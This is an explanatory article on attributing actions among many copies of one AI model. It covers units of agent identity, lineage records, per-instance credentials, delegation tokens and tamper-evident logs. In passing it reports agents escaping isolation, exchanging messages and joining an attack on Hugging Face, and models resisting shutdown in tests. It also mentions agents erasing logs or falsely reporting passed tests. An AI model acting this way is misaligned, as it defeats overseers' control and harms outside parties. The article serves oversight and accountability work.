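# Tracking and attributing the actions of many similar AI agents

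## What makes similar agents hard to tell apart

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Companies now run hundreds and sometimes thousands of agents, often on the same model and in the same files and services. Attribution means establishing, after the fact, who or what was behind an action or outcome. Tracking is the continuous form, in which a monitor assigns each action to an agent as it happens. Both are old problems for human users and ordinary software, but the usual methods rely on differences between the parties, and copies of one model have few.

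### Basic terms

A *model* is a trained neural network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights normally stay fixed while the model runs, so one model can serve any number of agents at once. An *agent instance* is one running copy with its own task, memory and tools. Agents can be counted in different ways. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count every running instance as an agent because each has its own context, the text the model is currently working from.

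The model only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to run a command, write a file or query a database, and the surrounding software executes it. The service that receives the request usually writes a line to its *log* with the time, the account and the request. Each recorded action is an *event*. The service identifies the account from the caller's *credential*, the key or token it accepts as proof of who is calling, so the account column can't distinguish between instances that share a credential. An instance may also sign its messages with a name, or *handle*, but any other instance could type the same name.

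A *fleet* is all the instances that one operator runs in one environment. A *shared deployment* is an environment in which many instances use the same services, files or accounts.

Fleets vary widely in size. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents, all running on an internal model, that solved a famous mathematics problem in September. The agents that worked on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. It is unclear whether the job needed so many agents, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said he has no evidence that it did, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Most organisations operate at a far smaller scale. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. But different employees'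 agents were already liable to interact in shared documents, calendars and codebases, which is enough to make a shared deployment.

### A deleted table

Take an invented case. An operator runs 200 coding agents on one model. They all work in one code repository, and they all reach the company's database through one *service account*, an account that belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Its name is `fleet-svc`. One afternoon a table of billing records disappears. The repository's history and the database's log, put side by side, contain these lines:

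| Time (UTC) | Source | Account | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13:31:20 | repository | `fleet-svc` | edit to the shared notes file |
| 13:52:48 | repository | `fleet-svc` | new script, number 0093, that changes the database's structure |
| 14:07:03 | database | `fleet-svc` | `DROP TABLE billing_history` |

Every one of the 200 instances held the credential for `fleet-svc`, so the account column rules out none of them.

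The operator cannot see the following sequence of events. Instance 17 mistakenly wrote in the shared notes that nothing used the billing table any more. Instance 112, assigned to tidy up the database, read the note and wrote script 0093 to delete the table. Instance 41, which was working on something unrelated, fetched the latest code and ran all pending database scripts, including 0093, as a routine step before testing.

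Accounts like `fleet-svc` are common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under the identities of human users. In the same survey, 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. That is an easier task than the one facing the operator here, who already knows that an agent acted and has to work out which one. The survey had only 228 respondents, and a company that sells identity management for agents paid for it and helped to write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

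Participants at a workshop summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) pointed out that current authentication and logging assume an identifiable human behind each action. Agents do not join, change jobs and leave as employees do, so administrators give them whatever account is available. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), when an agent borrows a person's account, no later log can separate the agent's actions from the person's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) raises the same problem with calls that an agent makes on a user's behalf.

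A real case from July 2026 was much larger than the invented one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Three different questions

Which instance sent the command that deleted the table? Answering that is *action attribution*, and the answer is instance 41.

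*Causal attribution* here means identifying the instances whose actions caused the deletion. Any reasonable answer includes instance 112, which wrote the script, and probably instance 17, which wrote the false note. It is debatable whether to include instance 41, which ran the script without checking it.

*Owner attribution* means identifying who is behind an agent, and the answer can differ for each instance. For example, an engineer in the payments team might have started instance 41, an engineer in the data team might have started instance 112, and another instance might have launched instance 17. To find the owner of instance 17, the operator has to follow the *lineage*, the record of which instance started, copied, reset or succeeded which.

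Finding one of these answers does not provide the others. If the operator identifies instance 41 and shuts it down, script 0093 is still in the repository, and the next instance that runs the pending scripts against a second database will delete the table there too. If the operator opens the script first, they will quickly see why the table disappeared, but not which instance ran it, since any of the 200 could have. Nor will they learn who wrote the script, since the recorded author of that change is also `fleet-svc`. Tracing a cause often means repeating action attribution for earlier events, which in this case matter more than the last one.

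A customer whose billing records were in the table can immediately tell which company is responsible, but not which instance acted. Identifying the owner is much harder when the agent comes from outside the company. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains why. The affected service's operator can see the agent's actions and network traffic, while the model's supplier has logs tied to customer accounts. An outside report gives the supplier no efficient way to find the right session among the many running at once.

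Published work uses "attribution" for all of this, which causes some confusion. Reid and colleagues define it as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome. Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026) uses it to mean naming the product that wrote a piece of code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for the ability to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. That wording covers the act and the owner, but an operator could satisfy it in full for instance 41 without learning about the false note.

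### Why similarity weakens the evidence

When several people share an account, an investigator can often separate them anyway. They connect from different addresses and keep different hours, and each has habits of phrasing and characteristic mistakes. A cue of this kind is useful only to the extent that it is likelier under one suspect than under the others. If all 200 instances are equally suspect at the start, Bayes' rule gives instance $i$ the following probability once the investigator has observed a cue $c$:

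$$P(i \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{200} P(c \mid j)}$$

If all 200 instances would produce a cue equally often, the probability that any given instance was responsible stays at 1/200. If the cue is ten times as likely to come from instance 41 as from each of the other 199, the probability for instance 41 rises to 10/209, or about 5%. Three independent cues of that strength would raise it to about 83%. Weak cues can therefore add up, but only if they are independent and favour one instance.

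Most of the cues that tell people apart don't distinguish copies of one model. An address doesn't identify an agent when many agents share a machine. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, in which each run put all its agents, several hundred at the peak, on one large machine. Timing is not much more useful. Lin's team noticed many agents running the same file-restoring command at once, and found more generally that a major problem tended to recur across many agents and tool calls.

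Writing style can help identify which product an agent is, but it is less useful for telling copies of that product apart. Ghaleb trained a system on 33,580 pull requests (proposed code changes, each with a description) from five coding-agent products. It identified the product with a weighted F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean no errors, though the average fell to 0.84 when each product counted equally. Nearly all of the signal came from the descriptions and the notes attached to changes. The code itself added almost nothing, the reverse of what earlier work had found for human programmers. This doesn't help with the deleted table, because all 200 instances are the same product and would get the same label. A product is recognisable because its copies write alike, and the more alike they write, the harder it is to tell which copy wrote a sentence in a log.

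Copies of a model can be hard to tell apart even by their mistakes, because they tend to err on the same cases, whereas an odd error can identify a person. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how often copies go wrong together when inferring hidden facts about their teammates in cooperative tasks, such as which convention a partner was following in the card game Hanabi. Claude Opus 5.5 misread a teammate 11% of the time when it had evidence to go on. Three copies observing the same teammate all misread it 9% of the time, compared with about 0.15% if their errors were independent. When one copy was wrong, all three were wrong roughly four times in five. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, was wrong far more often (32%), but its errors overlapped less, with all three copies wrong together 16% of the time, about half as often as a single copy.

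Those copies were judging the same teammate. Instances with different coding tasks read different text and will presumably make more varied mistakes, so the 9% may not apply to a working fleet. The result is still relevant to the false note. If one instance believes the note, most other instances that read it probably will too, so an investigator who learns that instance 112 believed it has learned little specific to that instance. Switching some of the fleet to another model from the same supplier may help less than expected, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

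### Why interaction weakens it further

Instances differ in one respect, their context. Each has its own task and has read its own files, so the natural way to find the author of script 0093 is to look for the instance that had a reason to write it. This can fail in a shared deployment, where tasks and text move between instances.

In the deletion, for example, the command that reached the database came from a script that instance 112 wrote and instance 41 ran. Even a perfect detector of individual style would attribute the command to instance 112, which wrote it, although instance 41 sent it.

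Larger systems pass content between agents by design. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a later version of Cursor's coding fleet, which saves around 1,000 changes per second at its peak. Planner agents split a goal into pieces and hand them to worker agents, so a worker's task is text that another agent wrote. The agents also maintain a folder of advice for one another, and the system inserts the folder's index page into every agent's context at the start. A mistaken sentence on that page would reach the whole fleet, so finding it in one agent's context would not help distinguish that agent from the others. When two agents' changes to a file collide, a third agent merges them, and it may have written none of the substance of the change it submits. Collisions can be very frequent. In one run on the older version, 1,173 different agents touched a single file.

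A complete list of an instance's actions does not show where the content came from. According to Infosecurity Magazine, security investigators without a record of what an agent took in, and from where, can reconstruct what it did but cannot reliably establish what influenced it. The record for instance 112 would have to include when the instance read the notes file and which version it read.

Agents also react to the effects of one another's actions, and similar agents tend to react in the same way. In Lin's earlier experiments, many agents would try to fix the same small error and get in each other's way. Something similar would happen after the deletion, as tests that depend on the billing table began to fail across the fleet. By 14:10 the database's log might hold forty attempts to recreate the table, all from `fleet-svc`. Each attempt places one more instance close to the table around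 the time of the deletion.

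## Deciding what counts as one agent

Before the operator can match any of those forty attempts to an agent, they have to decide what counts as one agent. So far the list of suspects has had 200 entries, one for each running instance. It would have a single entry if the agent were the model they all run, and more than 200 if a restarted instance counted as a new agent and some had restarted during the afternoon. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) makes the general point that what it takes for an agent to stay the same over time depends on the level of abstraction used to identify it.

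### The candidate units

The model is the right unit for faults that every copy shares, but it can't be used to tell instances apart. If instance 112 accepted the false note because the model accepts notes too readily, a better model fixes all 200 instances. "The same model" can mean identical weights or weights that developers adjusted from one original training run. The looser sense matters when an operator uses one model to check another's work, because two models with a common origin make correlated errors and might also share any unwanted goals and coordinate more easily.

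An agent can also continue after its model is replaced. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a long-lived agent by its identity record, memory and code, and treats the model, server and chat account as replaceable parts. Zhao and Zhao switched one established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its memory and old task numbers. Anyone tracking it by model would have mistaken the switch for one agent stopping and a different one starting.

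A *session* is one run of the process that calls the model, with its live context. Sessions send commands, so it is natural to attribute actions to them, and an agent instance is usually one session. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for a similar unit, the particular AI system, on the grounds that telling such systems apart would help people investigate incidents and allocate liability. However, the proposal's definition leaves out memory, which can outlast a session.

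The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. Investigators also have a practical reason to tell agents apart by memory, because an agent's memory limits what it could have known when it acted. This only works if the memory is private. All 200 coding agents read the same notes file, so treating agents that share notes as one agent would make the whole fleet one agent again.

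How much context two actions share also matters for oversight. If a model writes code and then reviews it in the same context, the review can draw on the model's internal computations from writing the code, including any that would make it more likely to let a flaw pass. If the review starts from a new prompt, the model works only from the text in that prompt.

A single task or role can span several sessions. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents, built at Amazon, in which a role is a separate object called a *persona*, made up of instructions, a personality and lasting memories. Any number of agents can use the same persona at once, including none, so "the database cleaner wrote the script" might refer to any of a dozen agents. It would still help the operator find out who asked for the clean-up and what the instructions permitted. Roles can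 also matter in training. If developers rewarded copies that write code differently from copies that review it, the two groups may behave like different agents despite having the same weights.

Other agents see the handle, so it is convenient for reading their messages, but it misled investigators of the July 2026 incident. METR at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the agents' messages, was a stage of a joint project. It was actually the start of two agents' handles. The first agent had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task and set up the agents' main message board. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget, chose another name beginning with PHASEONE, and asked for the first agent's notes.

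The owner, finally, is the unit for permissions, bills and compensation.

Asking the agents which of these they are will not settle the question. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, wrote five definitions of a model's "I", each with rules for what counts as the same individual, what changes it survives and when it ends. Deleting a set of weights ends the individual under one definition, but under another the individual survives as long as some system still pursues the same goal. They trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues per definition and told each model about another deployment identical to its own. Before training, the models called that deployment "me" in fewer than 1% of replies. After training, models taught to identify with their weights did so in 70% of replies, those taught to identify with their goal in 80%, and those taught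 to identify with the running process in none. An instance's answer to "did you write script 0093?" may likewise depend on what its training taught it to count as itself.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two ways the law could identify AI agents. *Thin identity* ties each action to a human principal (the person the agent acts for), which lets courts hold people liable. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, which would let the law aim penalties and permissions at the AI agents themselves.

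Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law must be able to deter both AI agents and the people who use them. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee kills several people. Holding the company liable makes sense if a manager ordered the killings or if better supervision could easily have stopped them. But often the company had no way of knowing, while the employee could have chosen not to kill. So the law has to be able to deter the employee too. People who use AI agents are in the company's position, because they cannot predict every decision and watching each one would cost more than the agent saves. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect AI agents to respond to penalties as well, since the agents pursue goals and adapt to obstacles and costs.

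A penalty deters only if it reaches whatever has the goals. In one illustration, Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's misdeeds, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

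This is convincing for some agents and weak for others. A fine can deter an employee, who has savings, a future and a memory of being punished. Instance 41 may have finished its task and ended before anyone opened the log, in which case a fine would change nothing unless something with the same goals kept running and learned of it. Arbel and colleagues propose providing this continuity through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs run and humans own. The comparison between owner and employer is also imperfect. The operator of 200 coding agents cannot practically read every command, but they could easily have denied `fleet-svc` permission to delete tables.

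Tracing an action to a human is therefore enough when the human is identifiable, within reach of the courts and able to pay, and could reasonably have prevented the harm. The operator in the example probably meets all of these conditions. The owner of an agent that had run for months with its own budget might fail the last one, having already taken every reasonable precaution, and thick identity would be worth having in that case. Even thin identity requires distinguishing between some instances. If different engineers started instances 41 and 112, the operator has to tell the two apart to know whose agent did what.

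Thick identity also helps show what a remedy must cover. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models sometimes act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise can only reduce that behaviour if the goals behind it belong to the weights. If the goals belong to a single conversation or to a group of agents, preserving the weights does not preserve the entity that has them.

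An agent's goals can't be read directly from a log, because two instances might behave alike with different goals, or differently with the same one. Experiments give only hints. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when warned that the computer held their only copy, which would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models' goals extend to their copies. The evidence is weak, since the warning also makes the shutdown sound more final. A monitor that has to label events as they arrive must do so before such questions are settled, so thick identity can only be a hypothesis to test later, on events that already have labels.

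### A worked count

An orchestrator, an agent that divides up a job, starts four workers, A to D. Later, the operator resets worker C to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its earlier state, and C continues from there in the same session. Worker D is running out of room in its context, so it writes notes for a fresh session, which takes over the task. All of these sessions use the same model. The table has one row for each stretch of private memory.

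| Label | Session | Task | Where its memory begins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O1 | 1 | coordination | the operator's instructions |
| A1 | 2 | A | instructions from O1 |
| B1 | 3 | B | instructions from O1 |
| C1 | 4 | C | instructions from O1 |
| C2 | 4 | C | C1's memory up to step 40 |
| D1 | 5 | D | instructions from O1 |
| D2 | 6 | D | notes from D1 |

That makes one model, five tasks, six sessions and seven lines of memory. A line of memory is everything an agent could have in its context by the end of a stretch, traced back to the beginning. Worker C has two lines, which share their first 40 steps. After that, one includes what C did between step 40 and the reset, and the other includes what C did after the reset. Worker D has two because D2 has access only to what D1 wrote down.

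All of these totals are correct, so a statistic about "agents" means little unless it specifies what counts as one agent. Suppose C deleted a file between step 40 and the reset. The share of agents that did something destructive is then one in five if we count tasks, one in six if we count sessions, one in seven if we count lines of memory, and 100% if we count models. The worker now running as C has no memory of the deletion.

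### Copying, resetting, handover and merging

Each definition gives different answers when agents split, go back, pass on their work or combine:

| Unit | Copy, and both run on | Reset to a checkpoint | Handover through notes | Merge of two memories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | same agent | same agent | same agent, if the model is the same | same agent, if the model is the same |
| Session | two agents | same agent, if the process keeps running | new agent | new agent, or one of the two continues |
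| Line of memory | two agents with a common past | new agent with part of the old one's past | new agent | one agent with two pasts |
| Task | one agent, working twice | same agent | same agent | unclear if the tasks differed |
| Handle | two agents with one name, unless one changes it | same agent | depends on the new session's name | depends on which name survives |
| Owner | same | same | same, unless another person's session takes over | possibly two owners |

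Giving each agent a unique number fails to distinguish agents when one is copied. Zhao and Zhao note that if someone copies an agent's directory to a second server, both copies contain the same identifier. They therefore let only one copy at a time hold the authority to act. This works for copies that respect the arrangement, but a copy with its own working credentials could ignore it.

Resetting an agent to an earlier state does not reset the rest of the world. He and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, warn that "load checkpoint" can mean copying an agent's state, transferring the right to change it, or restoring old content. Software that treats these three operations as one can create a second branch without anyone noticing or reactivate an obsolete credential. In their design, a restored state becomes the newest step in the agent's history, with a pointer to the checkpoint it came from, so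 the steps in between stay on record.

Ordinary systems are built less carefully. According to METR, during the July 2026 incident, resets of the agents' containers returned an agent's memory to an earlier state and removed recent activity from its transcript, but the messages it had posted remained. If instance 112 had been reset this way at 13:55, script 0093 would still be in the repository, but neither the instance's memory nor its transcript would contain any record of writing it.

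In a handover, a new agent continues the task without the earlier agent's memory, and the earlier agent may keep running. The first PHASEONE agent was still running when it passed its notes to the second, so for a while the task had two agents, with the second working partly from the first's findings. An investigator who treated a handover as the same agent continuing would have to count these two simultaneous agents as one.

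Merging is harder still. Under L3M, an agent can change its own copy of a persona, and a human can publish the improvements for later wearers of that persona to start from. The later wearers' history then includes work by an agent they never interacted with. He and Yu would record a merge as a new step that refers to the exact state of both branches, but they leave open how to combine the contents. Splits and merges are also difficult for the filters that match unlabelled events to tracks, which is another reason to record them when they happen.

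### Labelling finely and storing lineage

No single unit serves every purpose, so the operator should avoid committing to one. They can instead start a new label whenever any definition they might later need would count a new agent: at a new session, a reset or a copy, and at a change of task, model or owner. Every event between two such changes gets the same label. If $L(e)$ is the label of event $e$, the rule for each grouping $D$, such as session or task, is:

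$$L(e) = L(e') \implies D(e) = D(e')$$

Two events with the same label then always fall in the same session, task and so on, and the operator can form any of these groups later by joining labels. In the worked count, joining C1 and C2 reduces the seven labels to six sessions, and also joining D1 and D2 gives the five tasks. The operator cannot split a label later without more evidence. For example, an operator who had logged only "worker C" could not separate what C did before the reset from what it did after.

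Lines of memory need more than labels, because they overlap. C's first 40 steps belong to both of its lines. For each label the operator therefore has to store the parent, the kind of link (started by, copied from, reset from, notes from) and the point in the parent's record where the new stretch begins. If label $\ell$ began as a copy or reset of parent $p$ at step $k$, the events in its line of memory are:

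$$M(\ell) = E(\ell) \cup M_{\le k}(p)$$

Here $E(\ell)$ is the set of events with label $\ell$, and $M_{\le k}(p)$ is the parent's line up to step $k$. For C2, the line is its own events plus the first 40 steps of C1. For D2, which began from notes, the line is just $E(\ell)$, which includes the event of reading the notes.

L3M already works much like this. Eisenach and colleagues keep a ledger of which agents exist and which agent is whose parent, and a log for each agent that only the surrounding software can write. Entries in both can be added but not erased. A rewind adds a marker to the log, so the agent keeps its name and the marker serves as the boundary between C1 and C2. A fork starts a new agent that inherits the transcript up to a chosen point. For operators who want a common format, *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV, a web standard for recording where data came from, to link tool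 runs, model calls and their outputs to a particular agent.

The main drawback is that the software has to control every start, copy, reset and handover, and record each one as it happens. If someone copies a directory by hand, the record will have no entry for it. The added computing time looks small. He and Yu measured about 32 microseconds per state change for their much stricter scheme, though in a simplified Python model without a real database. Storage is a bigger burden, because the operator has to keep abandoned stretches such as the end of C1, which may be the only record of something destructive. Every report is also harder to read until someone groups the labels, since there are seven for what most people would call five agents.

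Lineage is also weakest where agents condense what they know. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found records of origin in 153 of the 435 works it counted, but most were static logs that don't support tracing a change back or undoing it. It found the least research on preserving lineage when an agent summarises its memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, also found that memory systems often do little to help trace where a remembered item came from. D2's lineage leads to D1, but if D1's notes blended three sources into one sentence, the link cannot show which source was wrong.

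Even a complete record leaves some questions unanswered. The lineage of two copies shows where they diverged, but nothing in it makes either one the original. After a merge, the lineage identifies both parents but not how much of the result came from each. An instance can also be influenced by something outside its lineage. The stored links for instance 112 would show which instance or person started it and from what state, but not that it had read the false note.

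## Giving each agent an identity and recording what it does

Labels only help an investigator if the logs contain them. Even if the operator of the 200 coding agents knew when each session started and what launched it, the database would still record `fleet-svc` beside the command that deleted the billing table. To attribute actions by lookup, the operator has to give each instance its own proof of identity and get every service to record that identity.

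The idea comes from *IDs for AI Systems*, which proposed identifiers with one part shared by all instances of a system and another part unique to each instance. People would use the identifier to look up further information, such as past incidents and the instance's ancestors and descendants, much as they can use a tail number to look up the history of a particular Boeing 747. The proposal was mainly about companies that run AI systems for the public, where the instances deal with outside services. The operator of an internal fleet has an easier task because they control many of the services their agents use, as well as the agents.

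This is the log entry for the deletion, next to the one the operator could have had:

| Field | Shared service account | Separate identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time (UTC) | 14:07:03 | 14:07:03 |
| Command | `DROP TABLE billing_history` | `DROP TABLE billing_history` |
| Caller | `fleet-svc` | `coding/041/1` |
| Acting for | (none) | `engineer-p`, payments team |
| Key | (none) | fingerprint `9c1f…`, expires 14:40 |
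| Parent instance | (none) | none; `engineer-p` started it |
| Trace | (none) | `7be2…`, "fix the invoice tests" |
| Script | (none) | 0093, fingerprint `e4a0…` |

If each instance has its own identity, the entry identifies instance 41. If the repository also records these identities, looking up script 0093 identifies instance 112. Neither lookup identifies instance 17, whose false note affected the script only through instance 112's context.

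### Names

Gas Town, a system for running many coding agents at once, names each agent in a fixed format. Gas Town's *Agent Identity and Attribution* gives the example `gastown/polecats/toast`, which consists of a project, a role (a "polecat" is a kind of worker) and an individual name. The launching software puts the full name in an environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run. Git, which keeps the repository's history, then records the full name as the author of each change, along with the email address of the human who owns the work. Task records and event logs use the same format, so one search for `gastown/*` finds the work of every agent on the project.

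All this adds almost no overhead, and it would have been enough to show that instance 112 wrote script 0093. But the name is still only a label. Gas Town's documentation includes a one-line command for changing it by hand during testing, and an agent that can run commands could presumably run that one too. The names also persist across sessions, which helps when comparing workers but is too coarse for an investigation. In `coding/041/1`, the last part changes with every new label, for example after a reset.

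### A separate credential for each instance

To back the name with proof, the operator can issue credentials at launch:

1. The launcher, the software that starts agents, creates a new label and records which person or instance asked for it.
2. The software around the model generates a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking signatures.
3. An identity service checks what it can about the new process, such as which machine it is on, which program it is running and whether the launcher really just started it.
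4. The identity service issues a certificate that ties the public key to the label and expires after, say, an hour.
5. The software renews the certificate until the instance stops. After a copy or reset, the launcher goes back to step 1.

SPIFFE, a set of specifications already widely used for ordinary software, works much like this. Its identifiers resemble web addresses, so instance 41 might be `spiffe://example.com/coding/041/1`. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends building on SPIFFE and related standards instead of inventing new ones for agents. The draft requires exactly one identifier per agent and recommends short-lived credentials. It calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" because they do not convey identity, tend to stay valid for a long time and work for anyone who obtains them.

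The draft also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. This is particularly important when a fleet shares a notes file, because a confused or manipulated instance that could read its own key might paste it into the notes, exposing it to the 199 other instances.

"One identifier per agent" leaves a loophole, though. Operators often run many interchangeable copies of an ordinary program under one SPIFFE identifier, since it makes no difference which copy answers a request. Someone could register "the coding agent" once, use that identifier for all 200 instances and arguably comply with the draft. Even with strong cryptography, the identifier would not show which instance took an action.

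Even when each instance has its own identifier, a credential shows which key was used, not which instance used it. If instances 41 and 42 run on one machine under the same system account, instance 42 may be able to read instance 41's key file. Keeping the key in special hardware makes it much harder to copy, but another process on the machine might still be able to request signatures from the hardware. *IDs for AI Systems* calls the use of a genuine ID by a different instance "instance spoofing". The main defence within a fleet is to isolate the instances by giving each its own system account or container.

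How the instance presents the credential also matters. A *bearer token* works for whoever sends it, so a copy from an old log file works until the token expires. Alternatively, the software can sign each request with the private key. Kasselman and colleagues describe one format in which the signed part includes the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, which make a stolen request hard to reuse.

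A signature shows who sent a message, or at least whose key signed it, but not who came up with its content. Instance 112's signature on script 0093 would have been genuine, even though instance 17 made the mistake behind the script. The same limit applies to the signing scheme that agents sharing a credential devised during the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

*IDs for AI Systems* tentatively suggests that a saved instance keep its original ID when a user reloads it, since earlier incidents may help explain its behaviour. The paper also allows a new ID linked to the old one. For attribution, the new ID is better, as it is after any other reset.

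### A token for the person and the agent

The certificate does not show who instance 41 was working for. Operators can add this information with OAuth, a widely used system that lets a program access a service on someone's behalf without their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) distinguishes two ways to do this. Under *impersonation*, the agent receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the user when it accesses the service. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the user.

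To get a delegation token, the software around instance 41 sends the authorisation server one token for the engineer and another for the instance. The server checks both and returns a new token that identifies the engineer in the `sub` (subject) field and the instance in the `act` (actor) field. A request with only the engineer's token can't produce delegation, so leaving out the parameter for the instance's token can remove the agent from the record.

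The `act` field can contain another `act` field. Suppose instance 41 had asked a separate script-running service to run the pending scripts. That service could exchange the token it received for one that the database accepts:

```json
{
  "sub": "engineer-p@example.com",
  "aud": "billing-database",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/script-runner",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/coding/041/1"
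    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current caller, and earlier actors are nested inside it, with the earliest at the deepest level. If a database records only the current caller, its log will show `script-runner`, and the operator will have replaced one shared account with another. To prevent this, the database has to log the whole chain.

Jones specifies that earlier actors in the chain are "informational only", and services must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. So if the script runner is allowed to delete tables, the database can't refuse the command just because instance 41 isn't allowed to delete them. The operator has to enforce that restriction earlier, in the script runner or the authorisation server. The chain is also imperfect evidence of who was involved. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains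 for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors without giving common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain across several exchanges. An earlier actor can therefore be missing because it was never involved or because a server left it out. The number of entries isn't a reliable count of agents either, since an agent that exchanges its token twice can appear twice.

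Even a complete chain shows only that the authorisation server accepted the identities and that its rules allowed the combination. The engineer in the payments team asked for working invoice tests, and their name in the token does not mean that they asked for or knew about deleting a table.

### Trace and parent identifiers

An operator also needs to know what a command was part of. At the start of a task, the software can create a random *trace identifier*, which each program then includes in every call it makes. Each step gets an identifier of its own and records the identifier of the step that called it, so the records form a tree. Trace Context, a web standard, fixes a format for these numbers, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open-source monitoring tools, supports it. The branch that ends in the deletion might be:

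fix the invoice tests → prepare a database → run pending scripts → script 0093 → `DROP TABLE billing_history`

This shows that the deletion was a by-product of routine preparation, not sabotage by instance 41. However, a trace identifier is ordinary text that any program can copy or invent, so records with the same identifier normally, but not always, belong to the same task. Kasselman and colleagues recommend stronger *transaction tokens* for calls between internal services. A server signs the transaction's number and details, so someone who steals a token cannot change the details or use it for another transaction.

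Parent identifiers are for agents that start other agents. *PEDIGREE* (Rampalli, 2026) addresses sub-agents that share their orchestrator's credentials. It proposes giving each sub-agent its own key and a token that lists its ancestors. The parent signs the child's token, which can't grant permissions the parent lacks or outlast the parent's own token. The service receiving a request has to check every token in the chain.

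Suppose that instance 17's parent had signed its token in this way. The operator could prove that the parent's key authorised instance 17's key, which is a good start for finding the owner. The signature would not prove that the parent told instance 17 to write the false note, or even that instance 17 was a separate agent, since a misbehaving parent could create a child's key and use it itself. Links are also easy to avoid. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that a user can copy an old instance's inputs into a new one by hand.

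### A log the agents cannot change

An agent that can edit the log can erase its own entries. The service that receives an agent's command should therefore record it and send the record to a separate system, where the fleet's credentials don't permit changes or deletions.

Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an entry:

- the agent, and any user or system it is acting for
- the resource, the requested action and whether the service allowed it
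- the time, and a number that links related requests
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access, and its cause

The list leaves out what an agent read, so the operator should add the fingerprint of every script and the version of every shared file that an instance reads. An investigator could then trace a link from instance 112 to instance 17, although a record that instance 112 read the note does not prove that it acted on it.

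To make changes to old entries detectable, each entry can include a fingerprint that depends on the one before. If $e_n$ is the content of entry $n$ and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge, the system computes:

$$h_n = H(e_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the system should also send the latest fingerprint somewhere else, perhaps once a minute. A forger could then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without contradicting the outside copy.

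None of this shows that an entry was true when the service wrote it, or that the service recorded every command. The operator can look for gaps by comparing independent records. If the software around instance 41 counted 312 calls to the database and the database logged 313 from that identity, either the software missed a call or something else used instance 41's key.

Agents' reports of their own work need similar care, because a signature on "all tests passed" shows which agent made the claim, but the claim can still be false. Rampalli proposes that an agent sign the outcome of a task and state whether the result is self-reported or whether a tool, another agent or a human verified it.

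### Overhead, storage and privacy

Issuing credentials takes little computing power, but the fleet comes to depend on the identity service. If $N$ instances hold credentials that last for time $T$ and renew them halfway through, the service handles $2N/T$ renewals per unit of time. That is 400 an hour for 200 instances with one-hour credentials, and 4,000 a minute for 10,000 instances with five-minute credentials. Shorter lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but they also let a short outage stop the whole fleet. An hour is therefore a reasonable starting lifetime for the coding agents' credentials.

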